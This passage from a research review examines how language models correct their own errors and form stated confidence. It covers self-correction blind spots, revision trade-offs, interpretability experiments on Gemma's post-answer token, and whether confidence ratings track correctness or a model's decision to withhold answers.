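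The remedy may also improve metacognitive sensitivity, since some wrong answers received confidence near zero when presented as the user's but up to 60% when presented as the model's. But the study doesn't report AUROC, so a developer who wants to use confidence to choose which answers to check would have to measure sensitivity separately.

### Errors that models correct only in someone else's text

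Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, used a similar contrast to study correction. He planted the same error either in the user's message or in the model's unfinished response, then let the model continue. The errors ranged from wrong answers to trivial questions to faulty steps in long mathematical solutions. His measure, the blind spot, is

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after an error in the model's own turn}}{\text{accuracy after the same error in the user's message}}$$

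A model's blind spot is how much less often, in percentage terms, it recovers from an error in its own turn than from the same error in a user's turn. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that answer without long reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B was among the worst, at 97% on school maths. For every hundred problems it got right after a user's error, it got about three right when the same error was placed in its own turn. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, had a blind spot of 41%.

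A model that corrects the user's error has the knowledge to do so, but it fails to start checking its own answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced this blind spot by 89%. Tsui blames the training data, because the typical response in common collections of example answers contains no word like "wait" or "however" that signals a correction. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples that contained corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%, even though nearly all the examples came from outside mathematics.

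He also found a direction in the activations of two small models that distinguishes errors in the user's message from errors in the model's turn. Steering the model towards the "user" side made it correct more of its own errors, while random directions of the same size mostly had little effect. The word "Wait" barely moved the activations along this direction, so it must work in some other way.

As in the ownership study, the errors were planted, which limits what we can conclude. The two conditions also set different tasks, since replying to a user's mistake invites a correction and finishing one's own sentence does not. When Tsui presented errors that models had actually made and left uncorrected as a user's errors, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Missing knowledge may matter more here than failing to check, although the test doesn't show which.

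### Do these findings agree?

In all three studies, models treated text in their own turn more favourably than the same text from elsewhere. The effect sizes are roughly compatible where they can be compared. For Gemma 3 27B, seeing its own answer raised confidence by 20 points in the advice study, and moving an answer from the user's message to the model's turn raised it by 16 points in the ownership study's probability-based measure. However, the baselines differ, since the answer was hidden in the advice study's baseline and attributed to the user in the ownership study's.

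The findings on deference appear to conflict. Models doubted answers that came from users and corrected users' errors, yet they deferred to an adviser who was no more accurate than chance. Differences between the tasks explain some of this, because a model can doubt an answer it is assessing and still defer when someone argues for a different one. Sanz-Guerrero and Tsui gave the model one answer to assess, with nobody arguing for another. In the advice study, a second party named an option and the prompt invited the model to change its answer.

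It is less clear what makes an answer count as the model's own. Tsui varied the text's position in the conversation, so he limits his claims to conversational role. In the advice study, the bias disappeared when the answer was labeled in the prompt as another model's, apparently with the answer still in the same place. Position may matter by default, but an explicit statement of the answer's source may override it.

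### Asking a model to check its work

In practice, developers often ask a model to look at its answer again, without giving it any new information. Whether this helps depends on how accurate the model was to begin with. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the change in accuracy as

$$\Delta = (1-A)\,R - A\,H$$

where A is the initial accuracy, R the share of wrong answers that revision repairs and H the share of right answers that it spoils.

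Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a small reasoning model from Microsoft, shows why strong models gain little from revising their answers. It answered 1,220 of 1,319 school maths problems correctly. Revision repaired 27 of its 99 errors (27%) and spoiled only 31 of its correct answers (2.5%), but the total fell by four. At that accuracy, revision raises the total only if the repair rate is more than twelve times the spoiling rate. Many of the model's reasoning chains hit a length limit, so it might have done better with a higher one.

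Models have more room to improve on tasks where their first answers are less accurate. The same model gained 7.3 points on questions about cause and effect, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, another small reasoning model, gained 11.2. Across all 29 open models, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests of reading comprehension but in only 10 of 28 tests of school maths. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes Li's related finding that weaker models correct a larger share of their errors than stronger models, whose errors are harder to fix.

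Prompts that push models harder to change their answers don't solve the problem. In Zhang's reading test, they added more spoiled answers than corrected ones. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, likewise found that prompts which made models better at keeping right answers could make them worse at fixing wrong ones, and vice versa. Signal detection theory predicts this trade-off if a prompt moves only the criterion for switching. To improve at both, a model must get better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which Yang and colleagues achieved by changing the training data.

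A model's initial confidence sometimes shows when revision is worthwhile. Qwen2.5-7B initially scored 80.8% on the reading test. Its accuracy fell to 72.3% when it revised every answer, but rose to 86.0% when it revised only those a classifier selected using confidence and other features of the first answer. For a different model on another test, the classifier blocked every useful revision, which prevented a gain of 28 points. Zhang treats these results as exploratory.

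The type of problem also matters. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) compared logic puzzles, in which a model can check a proposed solution clause by clause, with harder tasks that included expert-level multiple-choice questions.

| Model | Logic puzzles, before and after revision | Expert questions, before and after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 9.5% → 12.5% |
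| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 11.0% → 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 13.5% → 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 16.5% → 23.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (puzzles), Gemini 2.5 Pro (questions) | 97.0% → 100% | 34.2% → 35.4% |

On the puzzles, revision made at most 2.1 correct answers per hundred questions wrong. The gains on the expert questions are much weaker evidence of error detection. DeepSeek V3.1 initially got 13.5 of every hundred expert questions right. Revision made 8.5 of those answers wrong and corrected 17% of the answers that had been wrong, about the rate expected from guessing among six options. When a model starts below chance, even random switching raises its score. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10.6 answers per hundred and made 9.3 correct ones wrong, a net gain of only 1.3.

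Reasoning models may also gain little from being asked to check their answers because they have already done some checking. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, a 2025 benchmark study, found that adding correction methods to such models brought limited improvement and took a lot of time.

### Is a chain of reasoning further evidence, or a defence?

A reasoning model often reaches an answer partway through its written reasoning and then keeps writing. The later text could work like post-decisional evidence, which sometimes overturns the first choice, or it could merely justify that choice. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined 3,427 reasoning chains from each of eight models on mathematics problems. They used another language model to find every point where a chain reached a candidate answer, and people who checked a sample judged that it had identified 94% of these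 points correctly.

More than 90% of the passages between one candidate answer and the next left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first candidate answer made up 17% to 48% of the total and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

The 90% confirmation rate alone is not evidence that the later text merely defends the first answer, because an unbiased checker would also confirm most answers if most were right. The survival rate of wrong answers is better evidence. If the first candidate is right 75% of the time and the later text adds 2.5 percentage points, it corrects a net one in ten wrong answers. Text that only defended the first answer would correct none, but this is still a small gain for so much text.

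Tsui's results count against the idea that reasoning models stick to an answer just because they wrote it. Their blind spots were small and sometimes negative. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B reached the right answer to 92% of school maths problems after an error planted in its own turn and 89% after the same error in the user's message. Yet these models rarely correct their own first answers. A likely reason is that a planted error is often one the model would not have made, so the model can use its knowledge to detect it. A natural error comes from the same knowledge that the model then uses to check it, so the model can lack independent evidence of the error even if nothing else keeps it from changing its answer. A second-order rater misses some errors for a similar reason, because she shares the actor's noise.

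Most of the benefit of reasoning seems to come before the first answer. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on reasoning chains cut off after either one or six candidate answers. Training on the longer chains improved final accuracy by about 4 points, nearly all of it from better first answers and only 0.3 points from later correction. The models also wrote more text rechecking easy problems than hard ones, the opposite of what a system guided by its own uncertainty should do. All these tests were in mathematics, where a model can redo a calculation. Reasoning after the answer might help even less when the answer depends on recalling a fact.

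An earlier answer can influence a reasoning model in a new turn. In the advice study, OpenAI's o1-preview changed its answer on 42.6% of trials when that answer was hidden and 18.1% when it was visible. Relying on a visible answer may be more sensible for o1-preview than for Gemma, which answered immediately and could repeat the same computation. The second prompt contained o1-preview's answer but not the reasoning behind it, so the answer summarised work the model no longer had. Researchers could test this explanation by restoring the reasoning to the prompt. If o1-preview had been using its answer as a substitute for the missing reasoning, showing the answer as well should then make little difference.

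## Where a confidence signal forms inside a language model

When a language model is asked how sure it is of an answer it has given, it could compute its confidence then, from the question and answer. It could also have computed its confidence while processing the answer, and only retrieve the result when asked. The reported number might be the same either way. Kumaran and colleagues tested the two possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* by changing the activations of Gemma 3 27B as it rated its own answers to trivia questions.

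The prompt contained, in order, a question, the short answer Gemma had produced earlier, a line break (the post-answer token), and instructions to choose one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". It ended with a colon, and Gemma's output at that colon was the rating. Gemma got 77% of the questions right, and its ratings had an AUROC of 0.71.

The activations at the post-answer token can't depend on the instructions that follow it. But the prompt began by saying that Gemma would see a question and an answer it had previously provided, which may have triggered an evaluation. The experiments can therefore show that confidence forms before the model is asked for it, but they are weaker evidence that it forms whenever a model answers a question in ordinary use.

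### Steering, patching and swapping

The researchers first looked for the tokens and layers where steering changed the rating. They built the steering direction from 25 correct answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and 25 that it had rated "No chance", and applied it at one token and one layer at a time. At the post-answer token, steering raised or lowered the rating most at layers 21 to 25 of 62. At the final colon, the effect was largest at layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the control position, the token right after the post-answer token.

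The researchers used patching to test whether the post-answer token holds enough information to restore a rating. On 200 trials with high ratings, they replaced the input for every answer token with an average from other trials, removing the information about the answer. Ratings fell to the lowest class. Restoring the original activations at the post-answer token, at layer 25 alone, recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered nothing (−1.4%). Because the recovery was only partial, the information may also reach the rating by other routes.

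To test whether a restored activation carries a judgement of the answer or only the answer's identity, which later tokens could then evaluate, the researchers copied post-answer activations between trials with different questions. Activations from low-confidence trials lowered the ratings of high-confidence trials, and activations from high-confidence trials raised the ratings of low-confidence ones. Swaps between trials with similar ratings had much less effect. If the token held only the answer's identity, any foreign activation should have disturbed the rating in much the same way. This is good evidence that the token holds something like confidence, though a signal that the question was hard would transfer in the same way as a signal that the answer was bad.

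### The route from answer to report

To trace how the information travels, Kumaran and colleagues blocked attention between chosen tokens and counted how often the rating changed. They used a short prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, so that few tokens lay between the answer and the report.

| Blocked connection | Ratings that changed | Layers with most effect |
|---|---|---|
| Final colon reading the question and answer | about 10%, same as control | none |
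| Final colon reading the post-answer token | about 21% | 30–36 |
| Post-answer token reading the answer | about 20% | 22–28 |

Information seems to pass from the answer tokens to the post-answer token and then, several layers later, to the final colon. If Gemma had computed its confidence only when asked, the first row should have shown the largest effect.

With the long prompt, however, stopping the final colon from reading the post-answer token had no effect. The researchers suggest that the information instead passed through the hundred or more tokens of instructions in between. Stopping every later token from reading the answer changed 70% of ratings. When only the post-answer token could read it, 40% still changed. If blocking any connection changes about 10% of ratings, as in the control, then the post-answer token accounted for roughly half of the effect.

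The main results also held for Qwen 2.5 7B, for mathematics problems and for multiple-choice questions. In a reasoning model, Magistral Small 24B, patching and swapping worked at the post-answer token, but replacing that token's activations with an average had no effect. Information about the rating had built up over the written reasoning and could be read about as easily from its last token as from the post-answer token, so the model probably did not need the copy at the post-answer token.

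### What log-probabilities leave unexplained

The researchers then tested whether the stored signal merely summarises how probable the answer's tokens had been. Six measures of the tokens' log-probabilities (the mean, minimum, maximum, variance, and the values for the first and last tokens) together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. Layer 40 activations at the post-answer token explained a further 38%.

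This comparison favours the activations, which consist of 5,376 numbers at each layer, against six for the log-probabilities. The activations also come from the run in which Gemma gave the rating, whereas the log-probabilities come from the earlier run in which it answered. Gemma's ratings in the two runs correlated at 0.63, so part of what the activations explained may have been specific to the second prompt. But that can't account for the whole gap. If the two ratings are equally noisy, a perfect measure of what they share would explain 63% of the variance in either, and the log-probabilities explained far less.

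Steering or patching the activations just before the answer, or replacing them with an average, did not change the rating. This was more surprising because the network computes the probabilities for the first answer token at that position, so a rating that simply reads out those probabilities should respond to changes there. A probe could predict only about 20% of the variance in ratings from this position, compared with about 75% from the post-answer token. The probe in this analysis was tuned differently, which may be why the latter figure is higher than the one above.

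Kumaran and colleagues conclude that stated confidence reflects a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, in line with Fleming and Daw's second-order model. Whether that conclusion holds depends partly on a second study, which tested the same signal on error detection.

### Asking Gemma to verify and correct its answers

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* tested Gemma on 7,227 trivia questions in three steps. Gemma first answered a question and rated its confidence. It then saw that answer in a new prompt and judged whether it was correct, with only "Y" or "N" allowed. Finally, Gemma saw its verdict and gave a second answer. Gemma always printed its most probable token, so random sampling can't explain any error detection.

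Gemma confirmed 98% of its correct answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. The researchers summarise this as a d' of 1.67 with a criterion of −1.34. Here d' measures metacognitive sensitivity, or how well Gemma distinguishes its own right answers from its wrong ones, and the strongly negative criterion reflects a bias towards "Y". Under the standard assumptions, Gemma with the same d' but no bias would reject about 80% of its wrong answers and about 20% of its correct ones. The bias is not obviously a mistake, because without it Gemma would, per hundred questions, reject about 20 wrong answers instead of 8, but also 15 correct answers instead of 1 or 2.

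Gemma was much better at rejecting wrong answers that GPT-4o had written for the test than at rejecting its own. On a subset of 1,929 questions, it endorsed 59% of its own errors, 31% of plausible substitutes, 11% of easy ones and 2% of answers to unrelated questions. This resembles the contrast between natural and planted errors in the previous section. The difference is weak evidence for a separate evaluator, because a first-order system would also reject an answer it found less probable than its own.

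A probe trained on activations at the post-answer token predicted whether Gemma's verdict would be "Y" or "N" with an AUROC of 0.986 across all answers and 0.958 among wrong answers. A model combining log-probability, stated confidence and the answer's actual correctness reached 0.908 across all answers, and log-probability and stated confidence reached 0.715 among wrong answers. The verdict was largely settled before Gemma received the request for one. However, the probe's AUROC measures how well it predicted the verdict, and Gemma's verdict was "Y" for most of its errors. Kumaran later found that the signal tracks a model's commitment to an answer more closely than the answer's correctness.

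### Which corrections succeed

Accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first answers to 79.2% on the second. Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of those it had endorsed, and about a third of the changes produced a correct answer. The verdict strongly affected whether Gemma changed a wrong answer but did little to predict whether the new answer would be right.

The researchers argue that this gain requires an evaluation that weighs the possible answers differently from the process that generated the first one. But the first prompt told the model not to reason and produced answers of one to three tokens, whereas the second answers were typically longer and often contained reasoning. Writing more may have helped by itself. Asking the question again in the looser format, without the first answer or the verdict, would show how much of the gain depends on evaluation. Grading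 is also less certain for the second answers, because the grader, GPT-4o, agreed with simple text matching on only 84% of them, compared with 93% of the first answers.

Among the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, a probe on the post-answer token predicted, with an AUROC of 0.614, which changes would succeed. Stated confidence, log-probability and verdict strength combined did no better than chance. The researchers interpret the probe's signal as information about whether the model has the knowledge to fix its error. Given the sample size, the effect is probably real but small.

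The signal may also reflect something simpler than self-knowledge. A classifier that used only the wording and length of the questions and answers predicted second-answer correctness with an AUROC of 0.585, though that figure is not clearly limited to the same 856 cases. The corresponding results for the post-answer token were 0.679 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.862 for Gemma on a task with only three possible labels. A probe trained on trivia was close to chance at predicting successful corrections on that task, so it does not detect a general sign that an error can be fixed.

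### Restoring the signal and removing it

The researchers repeated the patching experiment with d' as the outcome. On 1,000 trials, replacing the answer tokens with averages reduced d' from 1.17 to 0.09. They then restored one position at a time. In a separate experiment, they left the answer intact and replaced one position's activations with an average.

| Position | Best d' after restoring it | Effect of removing it |
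|---|---|---|
| Last answer token | 1.23 (layer 15) | d' falls to −0.21 (layer 22) |
| Post-answer token | 0.89 (layer 30) | almost none at any layer |
| Token after that | no recovery | none |
| Last token of the prompt | 1.25 (layer 35) | d' falls to 0 (layers 40–60) |

Restoring the post-answer token raised d' for error detection from 0.09 to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the drop from 1.17. Yet removing that token alone never changed d' by more than about 0.06. These results are compatible if the last answer token carries the same information. At layer 27, removing only the last answer token left a d' of 0.82, while removing both tokens left 0.31. The post-answer token is therefore sufficient for much of the verdict but not necessary.

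The 74% result has two possible explanations, the same two that the swap experiment addressed for stated confidence. The restored activations may have carried a finished judgement, or they may have carried information about what the answer was, which the model then used to judge the answer at later tokens. Swapping post-answer activations between trials with different verdicts would help to distinguish these explanations.

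### Could one signal explain the results?

The paper concludes without hedging that language models spontaneously implement a second-order architecture. The argument starts from the premise that a first-order system can't detect its own errors, because when a model prints its most probable answer, that answer has the highest confidence by definition.

A first-order system's confidence in its best answer can still be low. If it gives that answer a probability of 25%, it should output "N" when asked whether the answer is correct, so a rejection alone is not evidence of a second signal.

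Another problem with the premise is that choosing the most probable token at each step doesn't always produce the most probable answer. Suppose a question asks for a city, and the first token is "New" with a probability of 40% or "Boston" with 35%. After "New", the next token is "York" with 55% or "Orleans" with 45%. The model prints "New York", which has a probability of 22%, although it gives "Boston" 35%. Someone who could see all these probabilities would know from this first-order evidence alone that another answer was more likely. The answers in the study were short, which limits this problem but doesn't remove it.

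The example also shows that the log-probability of one answer string reveals little. It leaves out the probability of the best alternative. Different wordings of the same answer, such as "JFK" and "John F. Kennedy", also split that answer's probability between them. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that the method used to compare token-based and stated confidence can change which of them looks better on identical answers. So even if stated confidence contains more information than the log-probabilities of the printed answer, it may not contain more than the evidence behind that answer.

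As in the abstention study, log-probability and stated confidence could be noisy readings of one signal. If each adds independent noise with a variance of v times the signal's, the share of variance in one that the other explains is

$$R^2 = \frac{1}{(1+v)^2}$$

This equals 10%, the figure for the six log-probability measures, when v is about 2.2, so two such readings can overlap as little as Gemma's did. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) similarly interprets the stored signal as evidence of a readout failure, in which the network holds useful information that is not reflected in the number it states.

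The abstention study also weakens the inference that unexplained variance reflects a second-order evaluation. Kumaran and colleagues trained probes on Gemma's activations from just before it answered multiple-choice questions. The probes explained 39% of the variance in the confidence that Gemma later stated, including 27 percentage points that log-probability confidence did not explain. Gemma had not yet answered, so this extra information couldn't come from evaluating a completed answer. Unlike open trivia, the task supplied the options, so the network could assess each of them in advance. But the result shows that information beyond log-probabilities can exist before the model has made a choice.

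Among Gemma's 1,764 wrong answers, the post-answer signal had a correlation of only 0.02 with the answer's log-probability. This seems to me the best evidence for the researchers' view, because the simple first-order account, which assumes a single signal, has trouble explaining it. Some errors must have had more evidence behind them than others, so if both measures reflected that evidence, they should correlate at least slightly even among errors. A defender of the first-order account would have to say that the log-probabilities of wrong answers mostly reflect wording.

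Researchers can test that defence by sampling many answers to each question, grouping them by meaning, and measuring how often they agree with the answer Gemma gave. This agreement rate would capture much more of the first-order evidence. The study drew 20 samples per question, but used them to measure how often Gemma was right, and included that accuracy rate only when predicting changed answers and successful corrections. If the agreement rate predicted Gemma's verdicts on its errors as well as the post-answer token does, there would be little reason to assume a second signal.

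### Information about failure that the model may not use

Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, show how much information a language model's internal states contain about whether its answer is correct. Without changing the model, they trained Gnosis, a small network with about 5 million parameters, to predict correctness from the model's activations and attention patterns. The table gives AUROCs for answers from Qwen3 1.7B.

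| Predictor | Competition maths | Trivia | Academic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities (entropy) | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Probe on the final answer token | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Gnosis | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

Gnosis did better than the single-token probe on all three sets, so the useful information is probably spread over the whole response. This agrees with the finding in Magistral that information about confidence builds up during the reasoning. A probe at one position, such as the post-answer token, may therefore miss much of this information.

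These results support the claim that log-probabilities are an incomplete record of a model's confidence, but not the claim that a separate evaluation follows the answer. Gnosis came close to its best performance with only the first 40% of the response, and by then a model solving a maths problem has often not reached an answer. Gnosis may partly be detecting how hard the question is. The maths set mixes several competitions, so a detector that only identified the harder ones would score above chance. A version trained on the 1.7B model also predicted a 4B model's errors almost as well as a version trained on the 4B model itself (0.93 against 0.96 in maths), which suggests that Gnosis picks up signs of error common to related models.

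Gnosis, which Ghasemabadi and Niu describe as a self-awareness mechanism, is a second network trained on tens of thousands of answers labelled right or wrong. Its success shows that the language model's failures can be predicted from its activations, but not that the model uses the same information when it rates or checks its own answers.

### Could later tokens be continuing one stream?

Even if a first-order account fails, the post-decisional account remains an alternative to the second-order one. Evidence could keep accumulating in a transformer after an answer, because each new token passes through all the layers and can draw on what the network computed at earlier tokens. The order of effects in the patching experiment (last answer token, post-answer token, end of the prompt) is equally consistent with accumulating evidence and with a separate evaluation whose result moves towards the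 output.

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* argues that answering and evaluating are different kinds of computation, like recall and recognition in human memory. A person who can't recall a name may still recognise that a suggested name is wrong. Similarly, the network produces an answer from the question alone, but at the post-answer token it can compare the question with a complete answer. This plausibly explains why later processing would add information, but it doesn't decide between the two accounts, because a running total can include new information of any kind. The accounts differ over whether that total still includes the evidence that produced the answer when the model reports its confidence.

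The experiments on activations just before the answer bear on this directly, but they are less conclusive than they seem. Replacing those activations with an average left stated confidence unchanged, but the same test also implies that the post-answer token plays no part in error detection, which the patching result contradicts. The test can miss a token's role because removing one copy of some information has little effect when other tokens hold another copy. Patching just before the answer is also uninformative, because the answer tokens had been scrambled. Even with perfectly preserved evidence about the candidates, the network could not have known which one it was supposed to rate.

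Steering is the better test because it can change a total even if other copies exist. Steering before the answer had no effect, which counts against a continuing stream of evidence. But the activations there held only weak information about stated confidence, so a steering direction based on high and low ratings may have missed the evidence that selects the answer. The result would be much more convincing if the steering were known to change the answer's probability.

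In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) describe a case in which the timing of evidence within the network matters. They tested four small models on word problems that required adding two single-digit numbers. All four models could complete the sum correctly every time, but they often accepted a worked solution that contained the same wrong total twice, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples". On test pairs made up of one faulty solution and one sound one, Qwen-2.5-1.5B judged only about 12% of pairs correctly.

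The models were mostly checking whether the two totals matched. Bertolazzi and colleagues identified attention heads that respond when the digits in the two places agree. Attention heads are small units that control which earlier tokens a position draws on. Changing the output of six such heads was enough to make Qwen detect many of the errors it had missed. These heads are in the middle layers, but a probe could read the correct sum only in higher layers. Attention at a given layer can use only what earlier tokens held when they entered that layer, so the middle-layer heads cannot use a sum computed in higher layers, even at a later token.

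The researchers then copied activations from layer 22, where the correct sum was available, into layer 1 at the next digit. Qwen's accuracy on the doubled errors rose by about 81 percentage points. The layers that did the checking had lacked this information, and supplying it was enough to improve the existing check without adding a new evaluator.

This case fits neither account neatly. The matching check is largely independent of the arithmetic, as the second-order account requires, but it is bad at finding errors because it ignores the arithmetic. An independent check is of little use if it is inaccurate, as with Fleming and Daw's rater when her own impression is very noisy. The repair works by letting evidence from the computation reach the judgement, which is closer to the post-decisional account. The models have at most 3.8 billion parameters and the errors were planted, so Gemma may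 fail to detect its own trivia errors for other reasons. But its post-answer token also reads the answer in the middle layers, so knowledge that emerges in later layers might likewise come too late to be used.

### An experiment that would decide

The three accounts make different predictions if researchers disturb the evidence behind an answer but leave the later evaluation alone. They could take questions that Gemma answers correctly and change the activations just before the answer until it outputs a particular wrong one. They would then ask for its confidence in that answer under two conditions with identical text. In the first, Gemma continues from the disturbed run, so later tokens can still draw on the altered activations. In the second, it processes the text afresh, without the disturbance.

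If evidence accumulates in one stream, the disturbed evidence still affects the rating, so Gemma should be more confident in the wrong answer in the first condition than in the second. In the earlier example with moving dots, a continuing stream gave the wrong answer a probability of 0.27, while an undisturbed rater gave it 0.02. If a separate evaluation produces the rating, confidence should be low and about the same in both conditions. A first-order system would not detect the error in the first condition, because its rating would follow the disturbed probabilities, which favour the wrong answer.

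Because any damage might lower confidence, the comparison needs a control in which an equally large disturbance leaves the answer unchanged. If the evaluation shares part of its evidence with the answer, the gap between the two conditions would be smaller, and its size would be an estimate of how much evidence the evaluation and the answer share.

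## Whether stated confidence tracks correctness or commitment

When a model rates an answer at 90%, the rating may estimate the chance that the answer is right, or it may reflect how committed the model is to the answer, regardless of the grounds for it. Correctness and commitment usually go together, so separating them requires measuring both, along with confidence, on the same questions. Kumaran did this in June 2026 with a design modelled on the rat waiting task.

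A model first answered a question. In a separate call, it saw the question and its answer and rated its confidence, using either the ten labels from the earlier studies or a number from 0 to 100. In a third call, it chose whether to release the answer to a fictitious user or withhold it, so that the user would get "I don't know" instead. The first two calls did not mention withholding. A rat's waiting time is the measure of its confidence, whereas Kumaran measured confidence before the choice and treated withholding as a behaviour to predict. The model also already had an answer to judge when it made this choice, unlike in the four-phase abstention study.

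Four models answered factual questions with four options (SimpleQA) and science and engineering questions with ten (MMLU-Pro), all without reasoning. They withheld between 6% and 83% of their answers. They always withheld wrong answers more often than right ones, though sometimes the difference was small. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o withheld 85% of its wrong answers and 65% of its right ones, while Gemma 4 31B withheld 17% and 14%.

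The study's main measure is the decision–truth gap:

$$\Delta_{DT} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

The gap is how well a confidence measure separates withheld answers from released ones, minus how well it separates wrong answers from right ones. A positive gap means the measure is better at predicting whether the model will release an answer than whether the answer is right. These results are for SimpleQA and use the label ratings as stated confidence.

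| Model | Stated: correctness | Stated: abstention | Gap | Log-probability: correctness | Log-probability: abstention | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.79 | +0.23 | 0.62 | 0.77 | +0.14 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.53 | 0.80 | +0.26 | 0.66 | 0.62 | −0.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.71 | +0.12 | 0.74 | 0.84 | +0.10 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.56 | 0.65 | +0.10 | 0.73 | 0.67 | −0.06 |

With four reasoning models added, the gap for stated confidence averaged +0.16 across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format. For log-probability confidence, the average gap was indistinguishable from zero, although the table shows clear exceptions. Removing the prompt's cautionary advice, which the four-phase study had also used, reduced the share of SimpleQA answers that GPT-4o withheld from 72% to 35%, but stated confidence still predicted withholding better than it predicted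 correctness in nearly every case.

### Why a gap proves little by itself

Suppose a model rates its answers at 90%, 70% or 50%, equally often, and each rating matches the share of those answers that are correct. If the model withholds every answer it rates at 50% and no others, its ratings predict withholding perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. They predict correctness with an AUROC of only 0.71, because a tenth of the answers rated 90% are wrong and half of those rated 50% are right. The gap of 0.29 is larger than any in the table, even though the ratings reflect only how likely each answer is to be correct.

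Any graded signal behaves this way when a model applies a cut-off to it. The cut-off makes the decision a direct function of the signal, whereas correctness also depends on facts the signal doesn't capture. For the same reason, a gap near zero for log-probability confidence mainly shows that the decision also depends on something else, not that log-probability confidence is the more truthful measure. If a model decided by applying a cut-off to its log-probabilities, they would have a large gap too.

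### Removing the part shared with log-probabilities

Kumaran recognises this problem and addresses it with a regression. For each model and question set, he fitted a straight line that predicts stated confidence from log-probability confidence and kept the remainder:

$$\text{stated} = \alpha + \beta \times \text{log-probability} + \text{remainder}$$

He argues that if stated confidence is only a noisy reading of the evidence for the answer, what remains after removing that evidence should predict nothing. If it also contains a readiness to commit, the remainder should predict withholding but not correctness. For the label ratings, the remainder had a median AUROC of 0.64 for withholding and 0.49 for correctness. In the reverse subtraction, what remained of log-probability confidence after removing stated confidence still predicted both correctness (0.69) and withholding (0.63).

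The argument depends on log-probability confidence being a fair stand-in for evidence about the truth. In support of this, it was the best predictor of correctness in these models. When Kumaran predicted correctness from all the confidence measures together, log-probabilities alone accounted for 42% to 87% of what the measures explained, while the stated ratings typically added about 2%. An imperfect stand-in would also leave some evidence about the truth in the remainder, which should push the remainder's AUROC for correctness above 0.5.

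Log-probabilities explained only 2% to 16% of the variation in the label ratings, so the unexplained remainder is nearly the whole rating. The remainder failed to predict correctness largely because the ratings themselves predicted it only weakly.

Clumped ratings also distort the remainder. If a model rates nearly every answer at 100, the fitted line still slopes slightly upward, so among these identical ratings the remainder is lowest where the log-probability is highest. Gemma 4's numerical ratings on MMLU-Pro are an extreme case. More than 98% of them were 100, and the remainder's AUROC for correctness was 0.215, almost the mirror image of the 0.80 that log-probabilities achieved. Kumaran treats worse-than-chance AUROCs, which went as low as 0.40, as strong evidence that the remainder isn't extra information about the truth, but clumping could also produce them. A milder form of the same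 distortion could make 0.49 an underestimate for the label ratings. It should also lower the figure for withholding, so that finding probably holds.

A more serious problem is that a poor estimate of correctness passes the same test. Suppose the evidence gives each of two answers a 70% chance of being right. The model estimates 90% for the first and 50% for the second, reports those figures, and withholds the second answer. Subtracting the 70% supported by the evidence leaves +20 and −20 percentage points. These remainders predict exactly which answer the model withholds but not which is right, even though the model only estimated correctness badly and acted on its estimates.

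If the evidence and the errors in judging it are normally distributed with equal variance, and the model withholds the half of its answers with the lowest estimates, then the part of the estimate that the evidence doesn't explain predicts withholding with an AUROC of 0.83 and correctness with an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance. Noise predicts neither outcome only if it enters after the decision signal, for example when the model turns its estimate into a label. So the regression rules out the view that stated confidence is just evidence plus reporting noise. It shows that stated confidence and the decision share something unrelated to the truth, but this could be either a readiness to commit or a shared misjudgement.

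Changing the stakes could separate these two possibilities, because how serious a mistake would be should affect the model's readiness to commit to an answer but not its estimate of whether the answer is correct. An experimenter could tell the model, before it rates its answer, that errors have very serious consequences and check whether the rating falls. The study's two prompts don't test this because they differed only in the third call, after the model had already given its rating.

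### The decision inside Gemma 4

Kumaran also trained two linear probes on Gemma 4's activations at the post-answer token, when the context contained the question and the model's answer but no mention of withholding. The probes predicted whether the model would later withhold the answer with an AUROC of 0.94, and whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.66. All the stated and log-probability measures combined predicted withholding with an AUROC of only about 0.82, so the activations contained information about the decision that the confidence measures did not fully capture. Results for Gemma 3 were similar (0.95 and 0.64).

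Gemma 4's trials fell into two clusters along the direction that best predicted whether it would withhold its answer. The smaller cluster held 15.7% of trials, close to the 15.3% of answers that the model later withheld. The decision therefore seems to have been nearly settled before the model was asked to make it.

The difference between 0.94 and 0.66 is weaker evidence about what the signal means. The network computes its decision without random sampling, so a good enough probe could reach 1 when predicting the decision. Correctness depends on facts the network may not have, so even a model that made the best possible use of its knowledge would show this kind of difference.

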